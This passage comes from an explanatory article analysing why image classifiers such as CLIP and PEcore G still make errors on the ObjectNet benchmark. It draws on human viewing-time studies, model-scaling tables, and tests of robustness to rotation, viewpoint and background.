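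A confusion matrix, which counts how often a model gives each wrong answer for each class, would show how many errors fall within these groups, but the published scores for the strongest models are only totals. The ImageNet-Hard results give a rough indication, since about 40% of the best classifier's wrong answers there were related to the correct label. However, that set mixes ObjectNet photographs with others, and the classifier chose among ImageNet's classes.

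Similar classes probably cause more errors on the full list. Adding class names can't correct a wrong answer, so PEcore G gets at least 2,190 overlap photographs wrong when it chooses among all 313 classes. It therefore makes at most about 8,310 errors on the 31,426 photographs of the other 200 classes, an error rate of up to 26%. These classes may be harder, or the longer list may contain more near-duplicate classes.

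Some mismatches between ImageNet's and ObjectNet's class names should matter less now than in 2019. In Borji's analysis, ResNet-152 classified only three of ObjectNet's benches correctly. ImageNet's matching class is "park bench", while ObjectNet's workers photographed benches at home. A tester can give PEcore G the label "bench" instead.

### Can people recognise the photographs?

The 95% reported for people in 2019 came from listing the objects in a scene. The viewing-time study by Mayo and colleagues comes closer to the models' task. They chose 50 classes that ObjectNet and ImageNet share, took 50 photographs of each class from each dataset, and cropped them to a square around the object.

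Each trial began with a cross on the screen for half a second. A photograph then appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, followed by a scrambled pattern for another half second to stop people from processing the image further. Participants then picked one of the 50 class names, with no time limit. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The 2,647 participants were online workers, and seven people saw each photograph at each duration.

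The 10-second trials show whether people can recognise the object in a photograph at all. Online workers were right about 90% of the time. Another 12 people took the same test in a laboratory on 200 of the photographs and came close to 100%. Mayo and colleagues think the online workers were more distracted, which seems likely because an experimenter stayed in the room during the laboratory sessions.

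Nearly every photograph in this sample shows something that an attentive person can recognise. Even if all 85 dropped ObjectNet photographs were unrecognisable and counted as errors, a perfect score on the rest would fall only to 96.6%. But the sample was easier than the full test, because the photographs were chosen for clarity and the classes for being unlike one another. The class list has padlocks but no combination locks, and sandals but no other shoes. It does include rulers, spatulas and matches, which Borji found easy to confuse.

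Borji concluded that many ObjectNet photographs are hard even for people. He prints 70 examples, including a printer in dim light, a moving fan, a very unusual helmet and a sock hidden by the hand that holds it. He relied on his own impressions and didn't test anyone, but his conclusion may be compatible with the laboratory result. He looked at whole photographs, many with small objects, while the volunteers saw enlarged crops. They also had a list of 50 names, which makes it much easier to identify a dark shape as a shovel.

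The easier conditions helped CLIP too. The largest CLIP model got 27.7% of the overlap photographs wrong in the standard test, but only 13.1% of the ObjectNet photographs in the viewing-time study. Together, clearer pictures, tighter crops, fewer names and less similar classes removed about half its errors. The remaining errors are mostly real failures, because attentive people make almost no mistakes under the same conditions.

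### Do larger models improve on the hard photographs?

Mayo and colleagues grouped the photographs by minimum viewing time, the shortest exposure at which at least half the viewers chose the right name, and tested dozens of models on each group. The table compares a small and a large version of three kinds of model. ResNets and the plain ViTs (vision transformers) are ordinary classifiers. People recognised the easiest photographs in 17 milliseconds and needed more than 250 milliseconds for the hardest. The gap is the model's ImageNet accuracy minus its ObjectNet accuracy on photographs of the same difficulty.

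| Model | ObjectNet, easiest | ObjectNet, hardest | Gap on easiest | Gap on hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 20.6% | 18.3 points | 28.4 points |
| ResNet-152 | 85.5% | 30.7% | 8.3 points | 42.0 points |
| ViT-S/16 | 83.8% | 23.5% | 11.2 points | 35.1 points |
| ViT-L/16 | 96.6% | 44.9% | 2.2 points | 35.8 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88.9% | 33.6% | 6.7 points | 15.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 96.6% | 70.1% | 1.5 points | 3.8 points |

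Larger ordinary classifiers narrowed the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet on easy photographs but not on hard ones. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, accuracy rose by 10 points on ObjectNet's hardest photographs and by 24 points on ImageNet's hardest. Only the CLIP family clearly narrowed the gap on both easy and hard photographs as its models grew.

Most of CLIP's gain in percentage points came on the hard photographs, where accuracy more than doubled. This is partly because the small model already got 89% of the easy ones right and had little room to improve. The ratio of right to wrong answers rose about 3.5-fold on the easiest photographs and 4.6-fold on the hardest, so the larger model improved a lot on both.

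The fine-tuning may exaggerate the contrast between CLIP and the other models. Every model except CLIP was trained partly on ImageNet's validation set, so the larger classifiers may have memorised more of the test photographs, which would widen their ImageNet lead. The ObjectNet scores don't have this problem, and on the hardest photographs CLIP scores 70.1% to ViT-L/16's 44.9%.

Even the largest CLIP model gets 30% of the hardest ObjectNet photographs wrong, compared with 3% of the easiest. Raising its input from 224 to 336 pixels did not change its score on the hardest group. Mayo and colleagues saw signs that CLIP's advantage on hard images starts to shrink in its largest versions. The newest CLIP models they tested date from 2021, so it is only a reasonable guess that PEcore G's errors are also concentrated in the photographs people find hard.

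It is difficult to say what these hard photographs have in common. They tend to show less typical objects, with poorer lighting, more blur or something blocking the view. The team looked for a clearer explanation in the *ImageNet-X* labels but found no link between the labels and viewing time. For example, people had marked an unusual pose in 21% of the easiest ImageNet photographs and 23% of the hardest, though ImageNet has few really odd poses.

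### Do rotation, viewpoint and background still matter?

No one seems to have published ObjectNet accuracy broken down by control for CLIP, BASIC, SigLIP 2 or PEcore G. So Barbu and colleagues' central claim, that the controls make ObjectNet hard, remains untested for the models that recovered most of the drop.

If PEcore G is about as accurate on overturned objects as on upright ones, its remaining errors must come mostly from labels, similar classes, poor images and unusual examples of an object. If it is still much less accurate on overturned objects, the diagnosis by ObjectNet's makers holds for at least some of those errors.

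Anyone repeating the 2019 method would again need to check whether the gaps could be due to chance. At PEcore G's accuracy, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 10 points between rooms and 7 between viewpoints. That is less than for ResNet-152, but a real effect of a few points could still go undetected.

### How well do CLIP models recognise rotated objects?

Several studies have tested this with 3D models of objects. The largest, the *Objaverse* test, used 12 random views of each of about 47,000 objects. Seven CLIP models classified each view into one of about 1,200 classes. The table gives top-1 accuracy for a single random view and the share of objects that the model recognised in at least one of the 12 views. The last column divides the first figure by the second, which gives the average share of the 12 views that the model got right for objects it recognised at least once.

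| CLIP model | Training pairs | Random view | Any of 12 views | Share of views right for recognised objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 400 million | 21.4% | 43.9% | 49% |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 29.1% | 52.3% | 56% |
| ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 27.0% | 50.3% | 54% |
| ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 32.9% | 52.1% | 63% |
| ViT-H/14 | 2 billion | 32.3% | 50.1% | 64% |

Most of the models' errors are on objects that they never recognise from any angle. The ViT-L/14 trained on 2 billion pairs got 67.1% of the views wrong. About 48 of those percentage points came from objects it never recognised, and about 19 from missed views of objects it recognised at least once. Even the best models missed more than a third of the views of objects they could recognise, which partly supports the paper's conclusion that the models are strongly overfitted to standard views.

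Rotation may also have caused some of the 48 points, because 12 random orientations may not include one close to the object's normal pose. The rest probably came from the long class list and the artificial look of some objects. The last column suggests that more data and larger networks make recognition less dependent on angle, although ViT-H/14 did no better overall than the smaller ViT-L/14.

*Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) measured CLIP's dependence on viewpoint using ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models in which all objects of a class face the same way. This made it possible to average accuracy over a whole class from each viewpoint. CLIP's average accuracy was 23.8%, and the best viewpoint for each class was on average 40.1 points better. This result depends less on luck than the best of 12 views of one object, because a good viewpoint had to work for the whole class. It can't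 show how CLIP does on real photographs, where people tend to choose one of the good viewpoints.

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* compared 38 models on real photographs and rotated 3D objects. CLIP models stayed accurate on ImageNet and on CO3D, a set of real objects filmed from several sides, but their accuracy fell on the rotated objects. The models with the best ImageNet accuracy lost less accuracy than weaker ones, but the strong classifiers BiT and Noisy Student still made many mistakes on poses that look easy to a person.

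### How do newer models compare with people?

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and vision models the same two-choice test. They took 3D models of objects from 51 ImageNet classes, rendered each in 180 random rotations, and ran Noisy Student's EfficientNet-L2 on the images. For each object they kept an upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet got right and, for 45 of the objects, a rotated view that it got wrong. The wrong option in each question was one of EfficientNet's top guesses.

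People with unlimited time scored 98.0% on upright objects and 98.9% on rotated ones. Five strong image classifiers scored almost perfectly on the upright objects, but the best of them, SWAG, reached only 70.1% on the rotated ones, where guessing would give 50%. The vision-language models GPT-4, Claude and SigLIP also did clearly worse on rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception, scoring 97.7% on them. Over 96 rotated images, that is about one more error than people made, but the score excludes any images Gemini refused to answer.

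The test is harder for ordinary networks than random poses would be, because a network had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated images. SWAG scored 82% on the rotated images that EfficientNet got right, which implies about 57% on those EfficientNet got wrong. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, and weighting the two groups to match would give SWAG roughly 78%, still far below human accuracy. All five classifiers had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet, which lowered CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet and may have lowered their accuracy on unusual poses.

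SigLIP is the most relevant model for ObjectNet because its successor, SigLIP 2, scores within 0.2 points of PEcore G. SigLIP's drop suggests that matching billions of images with text was not enough to make a model reliable on rotated objects. The newest models in the test date from 2024, and SigLIP 2 may well do better. Gemini came close to human accuracy on this task, though it is unclear why it did so much better than its competitors.

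Ollikka and colleagues also flashed the images at people for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. People's accuracy on rotated objects fell close to that of the networks, while their accuracy on upright objects fell much less. People evidently need extra time to recognize an object in an unusual pose. Even with these brief flashes, they made different mistakes from the networks.

### What about unusual backgrounds?

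There is less evidence on backgrounds. Kuhn and colleagues' small CLIP models lost 18.7 points on pasted backgrounds, and Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models had no special advantage on unusual backgrounds. Both results suggest that training a model to match images with captions doesn't by itself make it robust to changes in background, but neither study tested the strongest models of 2025.

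Pasted backgrounds are also a more severe test than ObjectNet's real ones. A plate in a washroom is out of place, but the photo still shows a real plate in a real home, with natural shadows and a plausible size. ObjectNet uses only four kinds of room, so moving an object from one to another probably lowers a model's accuracy by less than 18.7 points.

### Why can't these results be converted into ObjectNet points?

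The number of points that rotation costs a model on ObjectNet is

loss = Σ_r p(r) · (a₀ − a(r)),

where p(r) is the share of photographs with rotation r, a(r) is the model's accuracy on them, and a₀ is its accuracy on objects in their normal pose. The tests with 3D objects estimate something like a₀ − a(r), but for rendered objects on plain backgrounds and with different classes to choose from. The shares p(r) for ObjectNet are also uncertain, because workers could not place every object as requested and the rotation labels don't seem to be publicly available.

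The class lists alone make a large difference. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 29.1% on random Objaverse views with about 1,200 classes and 66.3% on ObjectNet with apparently 113. Ollikka and colleagues' test has only two options, so a model can score well by ruling out one wrong answer. A 20-point loss on the Objaverse or two-option test could correspond to a much larger or smaller loss among 113 household objects.

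The effects can't be added together either. A phone photograph of an overturned kettle may also be dark, with a hand in front of the handle. A model might cope with any one of these problems but fail when they occur together, and then no single cause accounts for the error.
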